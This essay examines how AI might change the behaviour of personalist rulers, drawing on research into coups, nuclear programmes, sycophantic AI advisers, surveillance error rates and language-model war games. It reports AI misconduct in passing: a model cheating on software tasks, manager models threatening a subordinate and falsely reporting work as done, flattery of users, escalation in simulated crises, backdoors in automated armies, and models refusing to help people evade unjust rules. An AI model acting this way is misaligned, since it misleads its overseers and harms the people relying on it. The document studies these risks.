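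The speed of replacement matters because plotting against a ruler is slow. Each plotter has to find out whom he can trust, and any of them could betray the rest. A dictator usually takes years to gain full control, which gives his colleagues time to notice what he is doing. If he could replace the palace guard and the secret police with AI within a month, his colleagues might still be working out whom to trust when he finished.

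Forethought expects that AI from a single project could contribute more to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A foreign government that expects its rival to be unbeatable next year has a reason to attack this year, even if its own leaders are cautious. Very fast gains in power could therefore lead other countries to start wars with a personalist ruler. But if conflict is most likely while a dictator is consolidating power, as Bak argues, a faster rise would shorten the most dangerous period.

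### Insiders and everyone else

Of the historical causes, weaker restraint by insiders carries over most directly to a ruler who replaces people with AI. Khrushchev's colleagues could dismiss him in 1964 because the KGB and the army went along. If both had consisted of AI systems that obeyed only him, his colleagues could not have enforced their vote. The change would be largest in party regimes, juntas and democracies, because a boss or a strongman already has no colleagues who can dismiss him.

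A boss still has to fear assassination and coups, and the research is mixed on what he would do without that fear. He might start more conflicts if fear of punishment deters leaders from starting them, or fewer if fear of a coup drives leaders to fight. Insiders can also push a ruler toward war. If Goemans is right that Galtieri feared his navy commander, an obedient robot navy would have made the Falklands invasion less likely.

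Rulers also depend on the population for taxes. A ruler who lived off data centres and robot factories would lose little income if a province starved. Forethought compares income from AI to income from oil, which tends to make governments less accountable because they no longer need their citizens' money. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point about elected governments.

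A ruler would also find it easier to impose a bad policy, because millions of AI officials could do the work that Mao needed a large, obedient party to do.

### Who would rise

Weeks's argument about violent men may apply less to rulers who gain power through AI. Many personalist rulers fought their way to power, but someone who rises by running an AI company or a government AI project has more likely spent his career raising money and managing engineers. If past rulers were warlike because of who they were, this kind of ruler might be less warlike.

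But we can't assume he would be peaceful. Anyone prepared to overthrow a government with drones is unusually willing to use force, whatever his earlier career. Forethought also considers heads of state and military officers among the people most likely to stage such a coup, and they would bring their existing habits. Among the personalist rulers in Kim's data, civilians started the most disputes.

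### Stronger armies

Rulers who fear a coup often keep their armies weak, but a ruler who trusted an AI army to obey could train and equip it properly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a human operator can control only one drone and may refuse an unethical order, and that AI removes both limits.

This could tempt any leader, including one with colleagues who can punish him. In the earlier example of an even-odds war, a leader gains 10 from victory, loses 10 from defeat and loses 4 from the fighting either way, so on average he ends up 4 worse off. If robots do the fighting, the loss from fighting might fall to 1. If they also raise the chance of victory to 70%, he expects to gain 3. A boss who loses only 1 from a defeat would expect to gain 5.7, compared with 0.5 before.

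Other countries would see the stronger army too, and many would make concessions to avoid a war they expected to lose. Personalist rulers might then conquer more by threat without fighting much more. Weeks found that these rulers lose more of the wars they start, but that might also stop being true.

An automated army wouldn't necessarily be safe for the ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that somebody could take it over through a backdoor, an insider's hidden instructions or a cyberattack, and that this could make coups more likely. A ruler who feared hackers as much as Saddam feared his generals might divide his robots among rival systems and stop them from sharing information. These precautions would weaken his army, much as similar ones weakened Saddam's.

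### The bomb

Way and Weeks argue that nuclear weapons are partly a substitute for a strong army. If they are right, a ruler with a strong army he trusted would have less need for them. He might still want them for prestige, or because a rival had better AI and he saw no other way to keep up.

The nuclear weapons programmes that did start might succeed more often. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and a ruler who promotes people for loyalty has trouble managing even a small fraction of that number. AI could supply some of the missing expertise, although he would still need uranium and the plants to process it. If a third fewer personalist rulers tried to build a bomb, but nine in ten of those who tried succeeded instead of half, the number who got one would rise by a fifth.

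AI might make some nuclear crises safer. A ruler who could order an AI system to retaliate if an enemy killed him would have less reason to fire early, and wouldn't have to trust his commanders with the decision. But then nobody could refuse to launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the world avoided nuclear war only because people had enough control over the weapons to disobey, and questions whether military AI could allow that. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a missile warning as a false alarm although his computers showed an attack.

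### If personalist regimes become more common

Suppose AI makes personalist regimes more common but no different from those of the past. The historical ratios then give a rough idea of the effect. Let other regimes start nuclear programmes at a rate of 1 and personalist regimes at a rate of 2.5, close to Way and Weeks's basic estimate of 2.49. If 20% of states are personalist, the average rate is:

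0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3

If their share doubles to 40%, it becomes:

0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6

The total rate rises by about 23% (1.6 / 1.3 ≈ 1.23). Way and Weeks's data contain 17 programme starts in 64 years, so this would mean about four more over a similar period. Even if every state became personalist, the total rate would be slightly less than double the rate when 20% of states are personalist.

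The estimate of 2.49 is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 6.7, so doubling the share of personalist regimes could change the total by anything from a 2% decrease to a 53% increase. The same calculation for disputes gives an increase of about 11%, using a ratio of 1.6 (Kim's country-year figure for bosses compared with democracies).

These figures hold only if personalist rule causes the difference and other states don't react. A state whose neighbour has a nuclear programme has a good reason to start its own, so the true increase could be larger.

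### Outside the historical range

The calculation is unreliable if AI makes rulers less dependent on other people than any past ruler was. The ratio is an average over rulers who all needed soldiers and officials, and there are no data on rulers who didn't. The effect of personalism might keep growing as that need disappears, or it might shrink, because some of what these rulers did, including seeking nuclear weapons, may have come from fear of their own armies.

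Counting states equally also makes little sense if one of them becomes far stronger than the rest. According to 80,000 Hours, no country currently earns more than a quarter of world income. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a simple model to show how a small lead could grow. Two economies follow the same path, but A is a fixed time c ahead of B:

E_A(t) = e^((t + c)^n)

E_B(t) = e^(t^n)

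If n = 1, A and B both grow at a steady rate, and A is always e^c times as large as B. If n is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating and the ratio of A to B keeps rising. If t is in decades and A is five years ahead, c = 0.5. With n = 1, A stays about 1.6 times as large as B. With n = 2, A is 3.5 times as large after one decade and 26 times after three. Nobody knows whether AI will make growth accelerate like this, or for how long.

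If a personalist ruler controlled country A, his character and plans would matter much more than an average over 150 states. Other countries might give in to him without a fight, so the number of wars could fall even as he took whatever he wanted. Forethought thinks that the United States currently leads in AI, and that the leaders of a successful coup in the leading country could eventually control the rest of the world.

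A single world ruler would have no other state to fight or to build nuclear weapons against, so the statistics on interstate disputes and nuclear weapons programs would not apply to him. He could still face rebellions and commit massacres.

The research on policy errors would be more relevant, but a world ruler would lack most of what has limited such errors. He couldn't buy grain abroad after a failed harvest, as Khrushchev did, and his subjects would have nowhere to flee and no foreign country to compare their own with. Suppose any ruler has a 10% chance of making a catastrophic mistake. Among 150 equally large states whose rulers err independently, about 15 would suffer a catastrophe. Under one world ruler, there would be a 10% chance that everyone suffered it together. The expected number of victims is the same, but under a world ruler no one would be left outside the catastrophe to help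 or to correct the mistake.

Many bad policies have ended only when the ruler died, but with AI, a ruler's death might change very little. Forethought suggests that AI systems could preserve and pursue a ruler's goals far into the future, and Stead and Hobbs worry that values built into AI could outlast the people who chose them.

### Whether the AI would obey

Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help with any of this. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse to take illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. Forethought recommends a similar rule, and says that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Such rules would help most against someone trying to seize power illegally. They would do less to restrain an established ruler who writes the laws, and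 it isn't clear what a law-abiding AI should do if a president and the courts disagree about what the law is.

Some current models refuse openly authoritarian requests. For *The Dictatorship Eval* in March 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios, such as building a system to disrupt protests and identify their organizers. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. But when Hall asked for routine changes to software that plainly served repression, such as fixing a bug in a social credit database, all five complied almost every time. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall hadn't yet checked those scores against human judgement.

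*Free Systems trains Claude directly*, an issue of Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic then began using the test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it. Training on a test can improve the score more than the behaviour, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers haven't seen. He also thinks the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards. They could, for example, order engineers to retrain it.

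Refusals by AI models may even help whoever is already in charge. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75% of the time, although in most cases they engaged with the reasons against the rule. A newsletter post with the same title (2026) adds that models were too deferential when users wanted to evade authoritarian measures like those in Hall's scenarios.

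The ruler may also decide what the AI refuses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. The models were also more likely to refuse to help people organize than to refuse to help them express an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful rally in support of the government. The study can't show that regulation caused this pattern, but it is roughly what a government afraid of collective action would want.

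A ruler also has to worry that AI will disobey him. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that the testing organisation METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR also saw a risk that future models would get better at concealing such behaviour. A ruler who dismissed his soldiers and relied on systems like these would be putting his own life at great risk.

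That might deter him, but unreliable AI is a poor replacement for soldiers with a conscience. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd protects it, while an AI system that breaks rules to complete its task could be more dangerous to the crowd than an obedient AI system.

It is also unclear whether refusals would survive in a hierarchy made up of AI systems. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a forum post, describes a test in which one model managed another that had refused a task. Models from every developer in the test except Anthropic threatened the subordinate. Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete, as a frightened official might. Models were more likely to suspect a test when they were the manager, so they may behave differently in real use.

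*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, partly because AI systems lack the honour and commitment that bind people to a regime. That matters less if the systems obey without either. A stronger reason to expect insecurity is that many of these regimes justify their rule by economic growth, and AI could produce growth while making workers poorer. A ruler who had automated only part of his army and police would still have to worry about those workers.

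### Suppliers and rivals

A ruler who replaces his officials with AI comes to depend on the companies that supply it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Most rulers would therefore need the goodwill of foreign companies and governments, and couldn't arrest or purge the people who run them. This dependence would be weaker for a ruler who already had the chips, since they keep working for years after delivery, and for an American president, who would have far more power over most of these companies than a foreign dictator would.

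Suppliers sometimes refuse. Hall describes a dispute in early 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, head of the American defence department, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. A government in that position can look for a more compliant supplier. OpenAI's *Our principles* commits the company to resisting the use of AI to consolidate power "in the hands of the few", but OpenAI can change that commitment.

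Rivals with equally good AI would be a stronger check. 80,000 Hours says progress might slow enough for laggards to catch up, and competition could give many people access to powerful models. Ministers, judges and opposition parties could then use AI to spot a power grab early and coordinate against it. AI could also improve record-keeping and reduce corruption, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), though its effect on institutions depends on whether it supports human oversight or replaces it.

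Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six AI systems used for purposes such as surveillance and policing in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that centralized systems under executive control often escaped formal oversight, particularly in security and military institutions. They also found that human oversight failed where the people operating a system ignored its rules. Keeping people involved may therefore not restrain a ruler much if those people approve whatever the AI proposes.

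Competition between states would make it harder for any one ruler to dominate the world, but it would also push each state to automate its army before the others did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries might insist that their adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Personalist rulers would probably be the hardest to persuade, because they have more to fear from human soldiers than other leaders do.

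## Whether AI advisers would reduce or deepen a ruler's errors

Even a ruler who kept his human soldiers and officials could take advice from AI. An AI adviser has no career to protect and no family for the secret police to arrest, so it could contradict him without the risks an official would face. It could also read every report from every province, which no minister has time to do. If bad advice causes many of a ruler's errors, an AI adviser might prevent some of them.

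Egorov and Sonin's model gives a rough idea of what a ruler could gain. An AI system with nothing to gain from the next regime would have no reason to lie, so the ruler could have a competent adviser without giving up loyalty. In the earlier example, she chose the weak adviser, at an average loss of about 15.9. An always honest adviser as able as the better of the two would reduce that to about 4.9. She would choose wrongly in 5% of contests instead of 38%, and her risk of losing power in each contest would fall from about 9% to 1%. Her subjects would suffer fewer mistakes, but she would also stay in power longer.

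Honest advice would prevent some wars but not others. In the even-odds war described earlier, a ruler who attacks only because his staff have exaggerated his chances would stay at peace if an AI adviser told him the true odds. A boss who has little to lose from a defeat would attack even with perfect advice.

An AI adviser could also admit that last month's estimate was wrong, which Putkaradze's frightened advisers can't do. But it would depend on the same officials for its figures. If steel output is 10 units below plan and the factories report a shortfall of 3, even an honest adviser that has read every report will tell the ruler that the shortfall is 3. It could do better only by checking the reports against something the factories don't control, such as how much electricity they use.

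The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI might turn dictatorships' wish to concentrate all information in one place, a handicap in the twentieth century, into their decisive advantage in the twenty-first.

### Data from frightened people

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) argued against Harari that AI would make a dictator's judgement worse. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that officials manipulate any statistic that affects their careers, so a system trained on those statistics learns the distortions too. Machine learning can also create self-reinforcing biases. Democracies have this problem as well, but their critics can point it out.

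Suppose two districts have the same number of dissidents, but the police begin with 60% of their patrols in the first. They will record about 60% of all incidents there. A system that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded incidents will then send 60% of them to the first district again, and the records will keep showing a difference between the districts that doesn't exist. If the ruler already believed that the first district was disloyal, the figures would seem to confirm it.

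Farrell calls the 2022 arguments "plausibility claims" and thinks that the political scientist Eddie Yang has since provided real evidence. Yang argues that people who fear punishment hide their views, so the data they produce contain less of what a censor's AI needs to learn, and the AI performs worse the more the regime represses. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

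In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang tested AI censorship on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. He scored the posts' political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, to approximate the systems that real censors use. The paper's abstract reports that the AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. In a crisis, people start to say things they had previously kept to themselves, so their posts contain language that was rare in the AI's training data.

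More data of the same kind barely helped, according to Farrell. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users, who didn't have to censor themselves in the same way. So a dictatorship's AI may work better when it can draw on what people write in free countries.

This remedy has limits. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) points out that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on foreign platforms, so Chinese censors still use human reviewers for ambiguous cases. Law also describes how a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150 in September 2025. Censors had not anticipated the phrase "150 years old", and discussion of it rose sharply on Chinese platforms, but they soon suppressed it.

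Yang tested censorship rather than advice, but a system that is bad at recognizing discontent would probably also be bad at telling the ruler how much of it there is. The ruler has other ways to find out, though. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up systems for petitions.

The dilemma should also matter less for foreign policy, because a ruler can't frighten foreigners into silence as easily as his own citizens. Even if Russians were afraid to speak openly before 2022, Ukrainians could say that they would resist an invasion. An AI adviser might therefore have judged Ukraine better than it judged Russia, but it would still have depended on Russian officers for accurate reports on their army.

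### False alarms and missed threats

Any system that looks for enemies of the regime needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough to flag someone. A low threshold catches innocent people and angers them, while a high one misses real opponents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma".

In their example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99% accurate. It catches nearly all ten, but 1% of everyone else is about 10,000 people. The first row of this table shows that case, and the other two show what might happen, with made-up error rates, if the regime demanded stronger evidence:

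| Evidence required | Real threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per threat caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | About 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 8 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Strong | 5 | 100 | 20 |

Even in the last row, nearly everyone on the list is innocent, and half of the real opponents aren't on it.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think this leads regimes to tighten control until people push back, then loosen it abruptly. Their main example is China's policy of suppressing covid completely. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. People received red codes without explanation and had no workable way to appeal. After protests in several cities in November 2022, the government dropped many of the restrictions within weeks.

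This is fairly weak evidence about AI. The codes were meant to find infections, not dissidents, and strict lockdowns would probably have caused protests even if officials had enforced them with paper passes. An episode in Henan province earlier that year is more relevant to the quality of the ruler's information. Bank depositors there wanted to travel to a protest about their frozen savings, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the data would have seen a health precaution rather than a banking scandal.

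Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't solve the problem, because no amount of computing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. That is true only if the error rate is fixed, and better AI could lower it. In their example, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would produce about one false alarm. Their other two reasons are stronger. People learn what the system looks for and stop doing it, and officials falsify its inputs. Local officials hide unrest when the leadership demands stability and exaggerate the threat when it demands vigilance.

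There is also evidence that surveillance AI helps regimes suppress unrest. The economics article summarized in the GDELT Project's *AI-tocracy* studied government contracts for facial recognition in China and found that local unrest led to more purchases, which reduced later unrest. This needn't contradict the calibration dilemma. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, which is much easier than finding unknown opponents among millions of people. Suppressing a protest also doesn't help the ruler understand why people were protesting.

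The same arithmetic applies to warnings of war. Suppose an AI system checks every day whether a neighbour is about to launch a surprise attack and is right 99% of the time. If such an attack comes once in thirty years, the system will raise about 110 false alarms for every true one. A leader with sceptical colleagues might learn to treat each alarm as a reason to look more closely. Saddam Hussein, who insisted on interpreting raw intelligence himself and already believed that Israel was planning to attack, might have taken each alarm as confirmation.

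### What flattery does to ordinary users

Today's AI models often tell people what they want to hear, even though the models have nothing to fear from users. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. They also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

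They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Compared with those who talked to a critical model, those who talked to a flattering one rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

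Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again. Some called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. That would be a serious fault in advice to a ruler about a foreign government, because he needs to know how that government will react.

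Another experiment, with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, had more hopeful results. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that AI advice on average moved people away from the choice they had been leaning towards. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite. The AI did flatter users and offer more arguments for the choice they favoured, but its advice was informative enough to outweigh this. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the moderating effect weakened.

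The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition. Suppose a ruler thinks he has an 80% chance of winning a war when the real figure is 50%. A candid adviser might persuade him that the chance is 55%, and a flattering one that it is 70%. In this case the flattering adviser leaves him more overconfident than the candid one would, but less overconfident than he would be with no adviser.

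The studies disagree more directly about whether people want sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more of it. Perhaps people want reassurance more about a quarrel with a friend than about other decisions. A decision to go to war could be either kind. It may depend on a question of fact, such as whether an army can reach a capital in three days, but it may also arise from a quarrel, as when Saddam felt wronged by Kuwait.

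Both studies provide little evidence about long use. Dana Calacci, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, has found that models tend to become more sycophantic the longer someone talks to them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with an AI, while a control group did not. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became almost as inclined to seek its advice as that of friends and family. The effect was small, at 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with a neutral AI, and came largely from feeling understood. A ruler who already distrusts his ministers might be easier to persuade to stop listening to them.

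### A ruler who chooses his own adviser

These experiments show that flattery from a machine can distort the judgement of ordinary adults, and there is no obvious reason why rulers would be immune. But a ruler's AI might be more or less flattering than the ones tested, because the participants had no power over the people who built their adviser. Most participants would also soon meet friends or colleagues who were free to disagree with them.

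A ruler can try several systems and have engineers adjust the one he likes. If he rates flattering answers even slightly higher, and always keeps the version he rates highest, he will choose the more flattering of any two equally able systems. After a few rounds, his adviser could be much more sycophantic than any system sold to the public. Companies have some reason to avoid making their systems this sycophantic, since customers will complain if bad advice costs them money, but few people can complain about the advice a dictator receives.

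The engineers who run an AI adviser would also be afraid of the ruler, because they have careers to protect. If the system predicts that an invasion will fail, the engineer in charge may decide that the system is faulty and retrain it before the ruler sees the prediction. Or he may make it hide a real danger, hoping for a reward from the ruler's rivals. The ruler would then have the problem Egorov and Sonin describe, but with the engineer instead of the adviser.

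A foreign company's model would avoid some of this, because its developers don't depend on the ruler. But he might suspect, perhaps correctly, that a hostile government had tampered with it. If the best models are foreign, he would have to choose between a better model he can't trust and a worse one built by people he controls, which is much the same trade-off he faced with human advisers.

The regime's own rules might also make domestic models worse advisers. The Chinese-developed models that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested were particularly likely to refuse political requests about China. A model trained to avoid criticizing the government in public won't necessarily do so in private, so the ruler would need a separate version for himself, and someone would have to specify which criticisms it could make.

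A ruler who knew that flattery was dangerous could use AI to avoid it. He could describe his own war plan as an enemy's and ask how to defeat it. Human advisers would soon see through this because they know what he is planning. He could also ask the AI about his doubts without anyone at court learning that he has them.

A ruler might consult two AI systems. If each independently misses a danger 5% of the time, both will miss it in only 0.25% of cases. But two copies of one model are likely to miss the same dangers, and so are two models trained on the same false reports.

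All of this would help only a ruler who wanted the truth and acted on it. Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai for warning him about the Great Leap Forward, and Putin invaded Ukraine despite Kozak's warnings. An AI system could have given the same warnings more often and with better figures. But it couldn't have voted either man out of office, and switching it off would have been much easier than purging Peng.

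### AI in decisions for war

Most debate about military AI concerns weapons and the choice of targets. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, instead describe two ways AI could affect the decision to start a war. First, automated defences might start a war that nobody intended, for example if two countries' underwater drones reacted to each other or a system struck back at a cyberattack. Second, AI could give leaders predictions and recommendations but leave the decision to them.

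In the second case, the danger is that leaders will defer to the machine. People tend to accept a computer's output (automation bias), and Erskine and Miller think this tendency becomes stronger when a system sounds like a thoughtful person. A leader may also find it convenient to treat the decision as the machine's. Erskine and Miller concede that their argument is speculative, but AI already helps intelligence agencies collect and analyse information, and contractors have reportedly tested systems that predict enemy attacks.

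Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, might affect a personalist ruler differently from other leaders. He would rely on the system too little if he ignored every answer he disliked, and too much if its answers supported his views. A cabinet that wants to stop a prime minister can ask how the system reached its conclusion, but a personalist ruler's staff would also have to question the ruler who had just endorsed it.

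Erskine and Miller report that the United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. These pledges rule out a launch that no person ordered. They do much less to prevent a ruler from ordering one on the advice of an AI system that nobody around him dares to question, since a human would still be in control of the decision.

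Some rulers might gain from giving up that control. Frantz and Ezrow argue that opponents doubt a personalist ruler's threats because he can back down without punishment. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A ruler who handed retaliation to a machine could make his threats more believable, but the machine might carry one out by mistake.

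### Language models in war games

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models each played eight countries over a simulated 14 days. The models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game, even when the game began without a crisis. Some of the escalation was sudden, and occasionally it was nuclear.

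In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. According to Payne, they also took little account of differences between opponents, which would be a serious weakness in an adviser on dictators.

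Later work found large differences between models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* cites a benchmark in which Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ruler who wanted a more warlike adviser could therefore get one by switching suppliers.

Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran longer games in early 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

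No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. One model that had seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced losing at a deadline.

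These results are a reason not to put such models in charge of a crisis, but they are weaker evidence of how the models would advise a leader. The models had only the information provided in the game, and every game produced a winner, which may have made concessions look like failure. A model that plays a superpower's leader in a contest may behave differently when an official asks it whether to mobilize. Developers have since released more capable models, which may not play the same way.

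The language of the question might also affect the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all the simulations in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of Japanese could make models more restrained. Earlier research found that models express different values in Arabic than in English, so a ruler in Riyadh and a president in Washington might get different advice from the same system. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to proliferation and arms control, which would be useful for comparing how models advise a government that doesn't yet have nuclear weapons.

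None of the war games appears to have varied how much the human leader's colleagues could restrain him. Rivera and colleagues varied the opening situation, and Payne varied the stakes and the deadlines. Payne also included crises that threatened a regime's survival, but juntas and democracies can face such threats too.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing the same crisis to a model many times and changing only the person asking, from a prime minister with a cabinet to a ruler who has just jailed his defence minister. If the model gave the ruler a higher chance of victory than the prime minister, it would be reproducing the flattery that rulers hear from frightened advisers.

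A more expensive experiment would put teams of people in charge of a simulated country. In half of the teams, one member would decide alone, and in the rest, the others could overrule or replace that member. The teams would all have the same AI adviser, except for some that would have none, for comparison. If AI advice reduced reckless attacks only where colleagues could overrule the leader, it would be a poor substitute for those colleagues.
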